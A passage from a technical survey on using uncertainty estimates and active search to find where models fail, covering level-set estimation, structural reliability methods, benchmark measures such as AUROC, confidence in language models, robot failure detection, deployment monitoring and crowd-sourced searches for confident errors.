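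Choosing by entropy, which seems the more natural way to find an edge, selects A. The surrogate leaves it unclear which side of the threshold A is on, but it already predicts A's loss to within about 0.1, so the tester would learn little from another evaluation there. Bryan and colleagues found that once this method selects a point near the boundary, it keeps selecting neighbouring points and leaves the rest of the space unexplored. Choosing by variance alone has the opposite fault of spreading evaluations over the whole space, including regions far from the threshold.

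They compared the rules on artificial functions by counting the evaluations needed before the surrogate put 99% of test points on the correct side of the threshold. On a wavy function of two variables, random choice took 617 evaluations, variance 207 and straddle 106. Entropy had not reached the target after 10,000. On a function with sudden jumps, variance took 4,306 evaluations, straddle took 963, and a score that multiplied σ by the chance of misclassification took 740. With four variables and a target of 95%, entropy reached the target after 6,121 evaluations, about as many as random choice and almost five times as many as straddle.

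**Restricted variance.** Huang and colleagues use a rule that first narrows the search to probable failures and then picks the least known of them:

score(x) = σ²(x) if μ(x) + βσ(x) ≥ λ, and 0 otherwise.

With β = 0, an input qualifies if its chance of failure is at least 50%. All three candidates qualify, and B has the largest variance. With β = −1, the chance must be at least 84%, and only D qualifies. The variance term favours failures unlike those already found, because σ is small near earlier evaluations.

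With β = 0, the rule's weakness is that it excludes inputs where the predicted loss is zero. In the made-up classifier, the score at 8.75 is therefore zero even under the short length scale. A tester could set β = 1 to include that input in the search, but would then also check more inputs that turn out to be fine.

### Classifying inputs until none are left

Straddle ranks candidates but does not indicate when the map is good enough to stop. Gotovos, Casati and colleagues (2013), in *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation*, turn the same idea into an algorithm with a stopping point and a guarantee. It works on a finite list of inputs, all unclassified at the start:

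1. Compute an interval of μ ± bσ for every unclassified input, where b sets the width. Keep only the part that overlaps the input's earlier intervals, so the interval can never grow.
2. If the whole interval lies above λ, allowing for a tolerance ε, classify the input as failing. If the whole interval lies below λ, with the same tolerance, classify it as passing. Neither decision changes later.
3. Among the remaining inputs, evaluate the most ambiguous one. Ambiguity is the distance from λ to the nearer end of the interval.
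4. Update the surrogate and repeat until every input has a class.

With b = 1.96 and no trimming from earlier intervals, ambiguity equals the straddle score. In the example, D's interval runs from 0.70 to 1.10, so the algorithm classifies D as failing without evaluating it. A's interval runs from 0.40 to 0.60. With a tolerance of 0.1, either class is acceptable for A, so the algorithm assigns one. Only B, with an interval from 0.21 to 1.19, needs an evaluation. The tolerance keeps the search from using evaluations on inputs like A. *Active Level Set Estimation for Continuous Search Space with Theoretical Guarantee* (2024) describes the same difficulty with points that the surrogate cannot classify even though σ there is already small.

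The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every misclassified input has a loss within ε of the threshold. It holds if f really is a random draw from the Gaussian process that the tester assumed, and if b grows with the number of inputs and evaluations:

b² = 2 log(|D|π²t²/6δ),

where |D| is the number of inputs on the list and t counts the evaluations. For 10,000 inputs and δ = 0.05, b starts at 5.0 and reaches 6.6 by the hundredth evaluation. Intervals this wide take many evaluations to clear the threshold. Gotovos and colleagues call their bound fairly conservative and used b = 3 in their experiments, which the theorem does not cover.

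Those experiments mapped where network delays to 1,568 servers exceeded 200 milliseconds, and where chlorophyll in Lake Zurich exceeded a set concentration. The algorithm and straddle performed about equally well, and both clearly beat choosing inputs by variance. The algorithm's advantage over straddle is therefore mainly its defined stopping point. In *Truncated Variance Reduction*, Bogunovic, Scarlett and colleagues also keep a list of unclassified inputs, but they choose each evaluation to reduce uncertainty across the whole list.

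### Structural reliability and failure probabilities

Structural engineers developed much of this method to answer a related question: how likely is a design to fail under random loads and variable materials? One evaluation may require a long computer simulation of the structure, and simulation methods that run the full model every time need thousands of evaluations. *Active learning for structural reliability* (Moustapha, Marelli and Sudret, 2021) identifies two milestones: efficient global reliability analysis, from 2008, and AK-MCS, which Echard, Gayton and Lemaire (2011) introduced. AK-MCS stands for active Kriging and Monte Carlo simulation, and Kriging is the engineers' name for Gaussian-process regression.

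AK-MCS begins by drawing a large random population of operating conditions. The engineer simulates a few of them, fits the surrogate, and then simulates the member of the population with the smallest

U = |μ − λ|/σ,

which is the member that the surrogate is most likely to put on the wrong side of the threshold. The search stops when U exceeds 2 for the whole population, so that no member has more than a 2.28% chance of misclassification. The estimated failure probability is the share of the population that the surrogate predicts will fail. Moustapha and colleagues report that this stopping rule has proved extremely conservative and leads to unnecessary simulations.

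U ranks candidates in the same order as entropy, so it would select A in the example. The fixed population limits how many runs this wastes. If the simulation is deterministic, one run gives A's exact loss, and the next run must use a different member. Yeh (2026), in *Inner optimizers in active-learning Kriging reliability analysis*, notes that the rule fails when the search can choose any point in a continuous space, because U is zero everywhere along the predicted edge, even in conditions that almost never occur.

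Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) applied the approach to machine learning components in aircraft in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*. One of their test cases is a neural network that detects runways in camera images. The search varies only the glide slope angle and the distance to the runway, and a flight simulator renders the image for each combination. Because the network either detects the runway or misses it, they pass the surrogate's prediction through a logistic curve to get a failure probability, and place the edge of the failure region where that probability is 0.5.

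Each round of their search adds three inputs. The first has high σ, to explore; the second is near the predicted edge; and the third is a random draw from the predicted failure region. All three choices favour conditions that are likely in operation, and for the first two this preference fades over time so that the search eventually covers the whole space. The final estimate adds up how likely each predicted failure is in operation:

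failure probability = Σᵢ p(xᵢ)g(xᵢ) / Σᵢ p(xᵢ),

where the sum covers a 500 × 500 grid of inputs, p(xᵢ) is the operational likelihood of an input, and g(xᵢ) is 1 if the surrogate predicts a failure there and 0 otherwise. Evaluating the surrogate 250,000 times is cheap, whereas running the simulator that often would not be. On test problems with known answers, Moss and colleagues obtained more accurate estimates than random sampling with orders of magnitude fewer runs. But the estimate inherits any mistake in the surrogate's map, including failure regions that it lacks.

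### Poor kernels, many dimensions and separate regions

#### Poor kernels

A tester rarely knows the right length scale and usually fits it to the evaluations so far. If those evaluations all come from a region where the loss changes slowly, the fitted scale can be too long for the rest of the space, and σ will then be too small where the tester has not looked. Zanette, Zhang and Kochenderfer (2018) add a variance term to their acquisition function and prove that the search keeps exploring in the long run even if the prior is wrong, but a long-run guarantee is of limited use to a tester with 100 evaluations. *AK-MCS-C2* (Jaber, Chabridon and Mougeot) instead adjusts the error bars using conformal prediction, which sets their width from the surrogate's errors on held-out evaluations without assuming that those errors are Gaussian.

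Distance between inputs may be hard to define. *Where World Models Break* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) searches over simulator settings of different types, such as starting positions and actions, and warns that settings can be numerically close without being similar in any useful sense. For text, Huang and colleagues can avoid using distance when other models have already answered the same questions. They set the kernel between two questions to the covariance of those models' scores, so it is high if the models tend to fail both or pass both. This assumes that the target model fails in similar ways to the others, rather than that nearby inputs give similar results, and including dissimilar models can make the estimates much worse.

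#### Many dimensions

For the squared exponential kernel, the guarantee of Gotovos and colleagues requires T/(log T)^(d+2) to reach a constant divided by ε², where T is the number of evaluations and d is the number of input dimensions. At 1,000 evaluations, (log T)^(d+2) is about 2,300 for two dimensions and 12 billion for ten. This is a worst-case bound, but it gives no useful assurance in ten dimensions. Many experiments use well under ten dimensions. *Evaluating Gaussian Process Metamodels and Sequential Designs for Noisy Level Set Estimation* (2018), for example, used synthetic problems with one to six dimensions.

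Some problems with many more dimensions are manageable. *Metamodel-based importance sampling for structural reliability analysis* (2011) reports efficient estimates with up to 100 random variables. In one of Yeh's 100-dimensional problems, methods that chose from a fixed population had a median error of about 1% in the failure probability, while a method that searched the continuous space with the same kind of surrogate was off by more than 60%. These problems are mathematical formulas and models of elastic structures, whose outputs change in regular ways. A language model's loss across a space of text embeddings may be much less regular. Moss and colleagues avoided a high-dimensional search by searching two flight parameters instead of image pixels.

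#### Separate failure regions

After tracing one failure region, a search finds a second only if σ stays high enough there for the search to evaluate a point, or if a random draw lands in it. Moustapha and colleagues point out that when failures are very rare, the initial population in AK-MCS may contain none.

Yeh measured how often searches miss a region, using test systems with several separate ways of failing, called failure modes. A mode counted as unlearned if its estimated probability was less than half or more than twice the true value. On three of these systems, a search that used a gradient-based optimiser to find the best-scoring input left at least one mode unlearned in 59 of 60 runs. In 45 of those runs, it never evaluated an input near one of the modes. On a fourth system, with 100 dimensions, the same optimiser left a mode unlearned in 14 of 20 runs, while AK-MCS never did.

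Across all the methods, 198 runs ended with an unlearned mode, and all of them underestimated the probability of failure. In 181 of these runs, the search used up its budget without meeting the stopping rule, so the tester can at least tell that the map is unfinished. The other 17 met the stopping rule even though their estimates were between 38% and 89% of the true value. Thirteen of those 17 chose their inputs from a fixed population, so this precaution does not remove the risk of stopping too early.

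The stopping rule adds up the surrogate's estimated probability of misclassifying each member of the population and compares the total with the number of predicted failures. A region that the surrogate confidently but wrongly predicts to be safe adds almost nothing to this total. Yeh recommends checking separately that the evaluations cover the input space, whichever method selects them.

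## Benchmark experiments on whether uncertainty ranks errors correctly

Theory gives conditions under which an uncertainty score should rank a model's errors first, and benchmark experiments test whether it does so in practice. The experimenter runs the target model on a test set with known answers, marks each output right or wrong, sorts the inputs by uncertainty score, and measures how well the ranking separates errors from correct answers. The score comes from the target model rather than a surrogate, and the experimenter uses the labels only to evaluate the ranking.

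### AUROC and the risk–coverage curve

In an invented example, a model answers ten questions and gets three wrong. When the experimenter sorts the answers from most to least uncertain, the wrong ones are in positions 1, 3 and 7.

The most common summary of such an order is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen error has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct answer, with ties counting as half. A perfect order scores 1 and a random order about 0.5. The example has three errors and seven correct answers, which make 21 pairs. The error in position 1 is ahead of all seven correct answers, the error in position 3 is ahead of six, and the error in position 7 is ahead of three. The AUROC is therefore 16/21, or about 0.76.

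The risk–coverage curve shows how the error rate changes as the model withholds its most uncertain answers. Coverage is the share of inputs the model still answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers.

| Coverage | Answers given | Errors among them | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 3 | 30% |
| 90% | 9 | 2 | 22% |
| 70% | 7 | 1 | 14% |
| 40% | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| 30% | 3 | 0 | 0% |

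The risk rises again between 70% and 40% coverage because the model withholds correct answers while the error in position 7 remains. A tester working down the same list finds two errors in the first three checks but doesn't find the third error until the seventh check. AUROC averages over the whole order, so it can hide differences at the top of the list, the only part a tester with a small budget will reach.

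### How a changed classifier can make a score look better

AUROC depends on which answers are wrong as well as on the uncertainty scores. Suppose retraining the model in the example corrects one error and leaves every uncertainty score unchanged. If that error was in position 7, the AUROC rises from 0.76 to 0.94. If it was in position 1, the AUROC falls from 0.76 to 0.56, even though the model has become more accurate.

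Averaging the selective risk over all coverage levels rewards accuracy, sometimes too much. In the example, a perfect ranking would lower the average to 6.5%. A second model that makes errors on 5% of inputs and has random uncertainty scores would average about 5%, so it would look better even though its scores are useless for finding errors.

When two models differ in accuracy, a difference between their AUROCs may come from their errors, their uncertainty scores or both. The cleanest way to compare several uncertainty scores is therefore to compute them on the same outputs of the same model.

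### Early results with image classifiers

Much of the early evidence came from image classifiers. The baseline score was softmax confidence, named after the function that turns a network's raw class scores into probabilities. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, write that this was the usual definition of confidence before language models, and that research focused on calibrating it, for example by temperature scaling. Deep ensembles followed in 2016.

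Shifted data is a harder test because it can disrupt both calibration and the ranking of errors. In a 2019 comparison by Ovadia and colleagues, cited in *What is Flagged in Uncertainty Quantification?* (Sun, van Breugel and colleagues, 2022), deep ensembles did better than other methods under such shifts. Sun, van Breugel and colleagues examine which inputs each method flags, since two scores with the same AUROC can find different errors.

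### Sorting flagged images by cause

An ordinary confusion matrix counts how often a classifier mistakes each class for each other class. Sun and colleagues build a version for a single input, the confusion density matrix, in three steps:

1. Run the classifier on a labelled validation set and group the examples by true class and predicted class. With digits, one group holds the 4s that the classifier read as 4s, and another holds the 4s that it read as 9s.
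2. Take the network's internal representation of the new input, the list of numbers from which its last layer computes the class scores.
3. For each group, average the similarity between this representation and those of the group's members.

In symbols, the entry for true class a and predicted class b is

Pₐ,ᵦ(x) = (1/N) Σ κ(g(x), g(x′)),

where the sum covers the N validation examples x′ in that group, g gives the internal representation, and κ is a kernel that measures similarity.

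Suppose the model classifies a new image as a 9. If the image strongly resembles 4s that the model classified correctly, Sun and colleagues call it a boundary example. If it resembles 4s that the model misclassified as 9s, they place it in a region of high misclassification. An image can belong to both groups. If it resembles the training data less than any training example does, they call it out-of-distribution.

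Each cause suggests a different repair. Out-of-distribution inputs need new labelled data from that part of the input space. Fine-tuning may correct boundary examples, because a small change to the model can move them to the other side of the boundary. Errors in a high-misclassification region away from the boundary may require a different representation or training set. Sun and colleagues illustrate this with a linear classifier and two small clusters that lie far on the wrong side of its boundary. Shifting the line slightly corrects nearby points but not the clusters. These clusters resemble the missing subgroup between 8.5 and 9 in the made-up classifier.

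They checked the sorting on Dirty-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that includes artificial, ambiguous ones, and added pictures of clothing as out-of-distribution inputs. The method identified all the clothing. For boundary examples, it reached an F1 score of 0.96, and for high misclassification 0.92. (F1 combines the share of flagged inputs that belong to a group with the share of the group that the method flags, and its maximum is 1.)

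They then sorted the inputs that three uncertainty methods had flagged. Clothing made up almost all of the 5% of inputs that deep ensembles rated most uncertain. Dropout sampling rated some of the clothing among its most certain inputs. Sun and colleagues suggest that extreme inputs can saturate a network, so that it gives the same answer whichever units dropout switches off. A tester who checked the ensemble's top 5% would therefore learn that the model cannot handle shirts and shoes, but almost nothing about which digits it confuses.

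The sorting may be less accurate in practice, because clothing is much easier to distinguish from digits than, for example, one hospital's scans are from another's. It also covers only inputs that an uncertainty score has already flagged, so it misses confident errors. However, the similarity to past mistakes does not depend on the uncertainty score, so a tester could compute it for every input and use it as a simple surrogate model.

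### Confidence scores from language models

In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) compute a language model's confidence in two ways. On multiple-choice tasks, they divide the probability of the chosen label by the total probability of all permitted labels. On open questions, they ask the model whether its answer is correct and divide the probability of "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No".

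Across seven tasks, five open models had average AUROCs between 0.749 and 0.810. Dividing the probability of a model's label by the total probability of the permitted labels makes a large difference for some models. When Gemma 3 4B sorted news articles into four topics, this raised the AUROC from 0.427, which is worse than a random order, to 0.718.

Xie and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B in three ways on the same data. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of example answers, GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, rewards outputs that score well, and DPO trains on pairs of better and worse outputs. The table gives averages over the seven tasks.

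| Version | Accuracy | AUROC | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

Supervised fine-tuning improved the ranking and the calibration, but it also changed which answers were wrong. On a sentence-completion task, the AUROC rose from 0.809 to 0.898 while accuracy rose from 80% to 91%, so it is hard to tell how much of the AUROC gain came from better scores and how much from the change in errors. The evidence that the scores themselves improved is stronger on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, where the AUROC rose from 0.829 to 0.908 although accuracy fell slightly, from 54.2% to 52.5%.

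Their explanation is that supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to match the frequencies in its training data, whereas reinforcement learning pushes probability towards whichever output earns slightly more reward. The results only partly support this explanation. GRPO left the AUROC almost unchanged. Both GRPO and DPO reduced the calibration error, and Xie and colleagues attribute this reduction to the gain in accuracy. The original model had already been trained with reinforcement learning, so the experiment does not compare models with and without it.

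The original model's confidence was usually close to 0 or 1. When Xie and colleagues used it to decide which trivia questions needed a document search, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share sent to search from 25% to only 31%. After supervised fine-tuning, the same change increased it from 2% to 84%. A tester who sets a confidence threshold on the original model would therefore have little control over the number of answers to check.

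### Confident errors on questions a model can answer

In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) looked for confident errors on questions that the model could answer, to test whether such errors occur only where a model has learned something false. They asked open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each question six times and kept those answered correctly every time. They then asked these questions again with different prompts, written to resemble ordinary requests, and collected the wrong answers.

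The models got about 4% to 11% of the questions wrong under these prompts. Simhi and colleagues measured certainty on the errors using the probability of the first token, the gap in probability between the two most likely first tokens, and semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers vary in meaning. They set the threshold for "certain" where it best separated errors from correct answers in a sample with equal numbers of each. Between 9% and 43% of the errors counted as certain, depending on the model, question set and measure.

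Those percentages are shares of errors, not of all answers. The model Mistral gave wrong answers about 9% of the time on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and 40% of those errors had a high first-token probability. Mistral was therefore confidently wrong on roughly 4% of the questions it had shown it could answer.

The same questions tended to produce these confident errors under different prompts, so chance variation does not explain them. For Llama on Natural Questions, the sets of confident errors from two prompts overlapped by 26% on average, compared with 5% for random sets of errors of the same size. The problem also persisted in a model with 27 billion parameters and grew worse after instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. About a fifth of Mistral's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5 before that training, and about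 a fifth had a probability of at least 0.9 after it.

Methods that withhold uncertain answers caught a much smaller share of these errors than of errors in general. The gap was smaller for probes, which are small classifiers trained on the model's internal activations. Repeating one prompt may give the same wrong answer every time. A tester could also compare answers across prompts that word the surrounding text differently, since these models had answered the same questions correctly under other wording.

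### Misleading context

False information in the prompt can also produce confident errors. *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (Zhou, Medina and Chawla, 2026) used a language model to rewrite the supporting passages for 3,000 questions so that they pointed to plausible wrong answers. Three open models then answered each question 15 times without a passage, with the correct passage and with the misleading one.

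The important cases were questions that a model mostly answered correctly on its own but mostly got wrong with the misleading passage. With the passage, the distribution of uncertainty scores on these questions narrowed and shifted towards lower values, most clearly in Gemma 3 12B. This is surprising because the passage conflicted with what the model had learned, which might be expected to raise its uncertainty. Zhou and colleagues show the change in plots but do not quantify it.

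Their score is also a specific one that treats the raw scores behind each token as amounts of evidence, and they compare only the most certain tokens in each answer. Their prompt for answering from passages told the models to rely strictly on the sources provided, so low uncertainty may be reasonable as a reading of the passage even when the answer is false. Someone testing a system that searches for documents before answering still cannot tell from the model's uncertainty that the document is wrong.

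Without added passages, the usefulness of uncertainty depended heavily on the questions. On TriviaQA, the average log-probability of the answer's tokens had AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.81 across the three models. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, the same score had AUROCs of only 0.55 to 0.60. Semantic entropy also performs worse on TruthfulQA. Probes on internal activations reached 0.69 to 0.79 there, but training them requires answers already marked right or wrong.

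### Stated doubt and measured uncertainty

All the scores so far use a model's probabilities, samples or activations. Most users see only the wording of the answer, which may contain a hedge such as "I think" or "might". In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested whether unprompted hedges reveal errors. They gave five open models 142 factual questions in two forms, one complete and one with a key reference removed. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

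The models asked for clarification or declined on 34% of the incomplete questions, so coverage fell from 98% to 66%, while selective risk rose from 39% to 52%. Only 6% of the answers to incomplete questions mentioned the missing reference or stated an assumption about it.

Across both forms, the models hedged in 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11% of their correct ones, but the hedges separated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of only 0.56. A tester who checked every hedged answer would review about 17% of the answers and find a quarter of the errors.

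These figures cover only the doubt that the models stated. The service that ran the models did not return token probabilities, so Sadi and colleagues could not test whether these probabilities would have ranked the errors better. They counted a plain statement as unhedged, and their instruction to answer "accurately and concisely" may have discouraged caveats.

A tester can also ask a model for a numerical confidence, but that number may differ from the probabilities behind its output. Hu and colleagues describe experiments in which a model is told that a coin lands heads 70% of the time. The model repeats this figure correctly when asked, but generates coin flips with different probabilities. They also distinguish confidence in one answer from uncertainty over all possible answers. Confidence is suited to ranking given answers for checking, while uncertainty helps to decide whether the model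 should answer at all.

### Why grading rewards guesses

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, offer an explanation for why models answer without hedging. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and zero for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Because guessing scores better on average whenever it has any chance of being right, developers who select and train models for high benchmark scores also favour guessing. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit.

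They propose stating a confidence target t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. If p is the chance of being right, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer costs nine points. A model that is 80% sure expects to lose one point by answering and should say that it doesn't know, whereas a model that is 95% sure expects to gain half a point.

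This account could explain why a model's stated doubt and its measured uncertainty differ. Right-or-wrong grading does not reward a model for expressing doubt, but the model's probabilities may still reflect its uncertainty. The findings of Sadi and colleagues fit this account, since the models usually answered incomplete questions as if they were complete. However, the study did not vary how the models had been graded or trained, so it does not establish the cause.

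### Failure detection in robots

A vision-language-action model plans a robot's movements from camera images, the robot's state and a written instruction. Many of these models output the movements directly as numbers, without probabilities that a tester could use to measure uncertainty. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lee and Har, 2026) estimates uncertainty by making small random changes to the model's weights. It compares the original model with four altered copies and uses the variance of the planned movements as the score. The robot follows only the original model.

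The main alternative to changing the weights is to keep them fixed and sample several movements by changing the random noise from which the model generates them. This measures variation that may be harmless, since there can be several good ways to pick up a cup. Changing the weights while keeping the noise fixed measures something closer to the disagreement between ensemble members, and doesn't require training several large models.

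Lee and Har compared uncertainty from altered weights with uncertainty from sampled movements on 6,000 simulated runs with moved objects, altered scenes or objects of a different appearance. The average AUROC for separating failed runs from successful ones was 0.866 with altered weights and 0.814 with sampled movements, and altered weights did better in all 12 groups of tasks. Both methods scored the same robot policy, so the gap does not come from differences between policies. However, the AUROC ranged from 0.64 to 0.96 across the groups. In five of them, the best score came from an entropy measure of how widely the robot's hand position varied across the sampled movements.

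The methods ranked differently on a physical robot than in simulation. Lee and Har trained the model to move a green cup, then recorded 50 runs with a black one, 20 of which failed. A novelty detector, which measures how unfamiliar the model's internal representation is, had an AUROC of 0.948, compared with 0.862 for the method based on altered weights. The same detector averaged 0.736 in the simulations. Novelty may predict failure well in a single task where an unfamiliar cup is the main reason the robot fails, but poorly where the robot often succeeds in unfamiliar scenes.

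The weight changes also need tuning. In 30 preliminary runs with the green cup, the AUROC was 0.75 at the best strength and 0.40 at three times that strength. The method requires no further training, but Lee and Har used labelled failures to choose the setting.

### Monitoring without labels

After a model is deployed, labels may arrive weeks late or never, and without them nobody can calculate its error rate or AUROC. A common substitute is to test whether the distribution of inputs has changed. In *Monitoring Model Deterioration with Explainable Uncertainty Estimation via Non-parametric Bootstrap*, Mougan and Nielsen (2022) point out that such tests raise alarms even when performance has not fallen. For example, if a column of random noise shifts, a model that ignores the column is as accurate as before.

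One proposed method monitors uncertainty by refitting the model on many random resamples of the training data and building an interval around each prediction. Part of the interval's width reflects typical past errors and is the same for every input. The rest reflects disagreement among the refitted models, so the interval widens on inputs for which the training data does not determine the answer.

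An experiment on eight tabular datasets tested this by sorting each dataset by one feature, training on the middle third, and moving a window of 50 examples across the whole range. It measured how closely each monitoring signal followed the model's squared error, with both on a common scale and 0 meaning a perfect match. For gradient boosting, a method that combines many decision trees, uncertainty scored 0.58 and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard check for a changed distribution, scored 0.61. For linear regression, the scores were 0.71 and 0.81. For random forests, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test did much better, scoring 0.50 against 0.74 for uncertainty. Uncertainty was therefore often the better signal, but usually by a small margin and not for every type of model.

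The test also favours uncertainty because it moves the inputs beyond the range of the training data, where the refitted models' predictions can differ. It does not include changes in the relation between inputs and answers. Such changes would leave the predictions, and therefore the intervals, the same.

Seldon's *alibi_detect.cd.model_uncertainty* documents a monitoring tool that computes the predictive entropy of every input in a new batch and compares the distribution with that of a reference batch. The user can instead have it count inputs with a margin below 0.1. Either way, the tool returns one result for the whole batch. At the default significance level of 0.05, about one unchanged batch in 20 will trigger an alarm.

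This kind of alarm does not show where the model fails. The batch may contain more ambiguous inputs that no model could classify reliably, or unfamiliar inputs that the model still gets right. A tester has to choose and label inputs from the batch to find out whether the model is failing. The absence of an alarm does not prove that the model is safe either. If the model makes confident errors on 20 inputs in a batch of 1,000, their entropies will be as low as those of many correct answers, and the batch's entropy distribution may barely change.

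## Audits in which people look for confident errors

A tester who works down a list sorted from most to least uncertain reaches the confident errors last, if at all. In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2011) object for this reason to uncertainty sampling, sampling near the decision boundary and choosing inputs on which several models disagree. These methods lead testers towards inputs on which the model has low confidence and away from confident errors. Attenberg and colleagues call mistakes on the low-confidence inputs known unknowns, because the low confidence gives some warning of them, and they call confident errors unknown unknowns.

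Their example is a company that keeps advertisements off web pages containing hate speech. If its classifier passes a hateful page as harmless, the company usually never finds out, whereas a bank eventually hears about credit-card fraud from the customer. Random checks help little. If 0.1% of pages contain hate speech and the classifier is right on 95% of each class, a reviewer has to inspect about 20,000 pages to find one hateful page that the classifier missed. Those pages will also include about 1,000 harmless ones that the classifier wrongly flagged.

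### Paying people to beat the classifier

The Beat the Machine system pays online workers to find web pages that a classifier gets wrong. In the first version, workers earned one cent for every five addresses they submitted and up to 50 cents for each page that the classifier had misjudged. Trusted reviewers took from a few minutes to a few hours to decide the correct class, so workers couldn't tell whether their way of searching worked.

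Attenberg and colleagues then showed workers the classifier's answer immediately, with a provisional bonus that became permanent after review. But harmless pages flagged as hateful are much easier to find than hateful pages classified as harmless, so workers mostly submitted the harmless ones. Some also submitted random pages and insisted that the classifier was wrong. The next version had a separate task for each kind of error. In the task for missed hate speech, the system could immediately reject any page that the classifier clearly labelled as hateful.

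The last change tied the bonus to the classifier's confidence, because a flat bonus pays as much for a near miss as for a serious error. A worker earned the full 50 cents if the classifier was wrong with nearly 100% confidence, and proportionally less if it was wrong with, for example, 75% confidence. Workers also earned a small bonus for pages that the classifier labelled correctly but with low confidence.

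### Comparison with a stratified sample

Attenberg and colleagues compared the workers' submissions with a standard quality check, a random sample stratified by confidence. This method divides the range of confidence scores into bins of equal width and draws the same number of pages from each. It usually finds more errors than a plain random sample, because it includes more low-confidence pages.

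| Classifier | Errors in the stratified sample | Errors among workers' submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Adult content | 16% | more than 25% |
| Hate speech | 9% | 27% |

In a quarter of the errors workers found, the classifier had been 100% confident that the page was harmless. About one submission in 15 exposed such an error. Most errors in the stratified sample were near the decision boundary.

The percentages measure human effort differently. Reviewers judged every page in the stratified sample, but workers saw the classifier's answer before deciding whether to submit a page, and their percentage excludes the pages they discarded. The experiment therefore compares errors per page reviewed, not per hour of work.

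Attenberg and colleagues also concede that a tester would find the most errors by sampling only low-confidence pages, although these errors would all be known unknowns. A calibrated model with two classes is wrong on about half of the inputs it gives 50% confidence, well above the workers' 27%. The argument for Beat the Machine therefore depends on the severity of the errors it finds rather than their number.

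Attenberg and colleagues checked whether the workers had found only isolated errors by training a new model to tell the hateful pages from the harmless ones among the workers' finds. The model did well on finds held out from its training, which suggests that the errors follow patterns. A model trained on the stratified sample's errors did worse on held-out errors from that sample. Neither model did well on the other's errors, so the two methods had evidently found different kinds of failure. However, some of the pattern in the workers' finds may come from the way people search, since a worker who finds one profitable page will probably look for others like it.

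A confirmed submission proves that a failure exists. The 27% depends on the workers' skill, their pay and which pages they thought to look for, so it is not the classifier's error rate in ordinary use. Suppose one classifier misses 1% of hateful pages and another misses 10%. If both miss the posts on one easily found forum, workers might submit the same posts against each and produce the same percentage. To estimate the error rate, a tester needs a sample in which every page had a known chance of selection.

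### Searching confident predictions by partition

Workers in Beat the Machine can search the whole web, but they have to decide where to look. In *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016), an algorithm chooses inputs from a fixed collection, and people only have to label them. The tester picks a critical class, for which false positives are harmful, and keeps only the inputs that the model assigned to that class with confidence above a threshold. The algorithm needs the model's answers and confidence scores but not its training data.

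The method assumes that confident errors caused by biased training data concentrate in particular parts of the input space. Lakkaraju and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained on black dogs and on white and brown cats. It may learn to rely on colour alone and then confidently label white dogs as cats. The method also assumes that the available features can distinguish the misclassified group, as whiskers or nose shape could for the white dogs. This second assumption fails for the patients with an unrecorded genetic variant in the earlier example.

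In the first of the search's two phases, the algorithm divides the confident predictions into partitions, each with a short description such as the presence of one feature and the absence of another. It adds one description at a time, favouring short ones that cover many of the remaining inputs. It also favours descriptions that group inputs whose features and confidence scores are similar to each other but different from those in other groups.

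The algorithm then treats the choice of partition as a bandit problem, named after slot machines. A gambler facing several machines with unknown payouts has to divide the coins between trying new machines and playing the best one so far. Here each partition is a machine, and a coin is a request for a label. After one check in every partition, the algorithm repeatedly chooses the partition i with the largest value of

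ū(i) + √(2 log N / Nᵢ),

where ū(i) is the average reward from partition i, Nᵢ is the number of checks there, and N is the total number of checks. It then draws a random unchecked input from that partition. Like the upper confidence bound for surrogate models, this score favours partitions that have paid well or that the tester has barely explored.

A partition runs out of errors as the tester finds them, unlike a slot machine, so the algorithm gives older results less weight in both the average and the counts. A result's weight is the number of unchecked inputs now in the partition divided by the number when the result was recorded. For example, a result recorded when 80 inputs remained has a weight of one half once 40 remain.

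#### Experiments with planted biases

Lakkaraju and colleagues used four datasets. For two collections of 10,000 sentences, one labelled by sentiment and the other by subjectivity, they removed subgroups from the training data. For 25,000 pictures of cats and dogs, they trained only on black dogs and on cats that were not black. For the fourth dataset, they trained on Amazon reviews of electronics and tested on reviews of books. They set the confidence threshold at 0.65 and had a budget to label 20% of the confident predictions.

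To test the partitions, they measured the entropy of the distribution of confident errors across them, which is lower when a few partitions contain most of the errors. It was 32–37% lower than when they shuffled the inputs randomly among partitions of the same sizes. They scored the whole method by cumulative regret, which is how far its total reward fell below that of a policy that always picks the best partition. Each confident error earned one point, minus a small penalty for labelling. On all four datasets, the method had lower regret than random choice, two searches for inputs unlike the training data, and a search that checked the least confident of the remaining predictions first.

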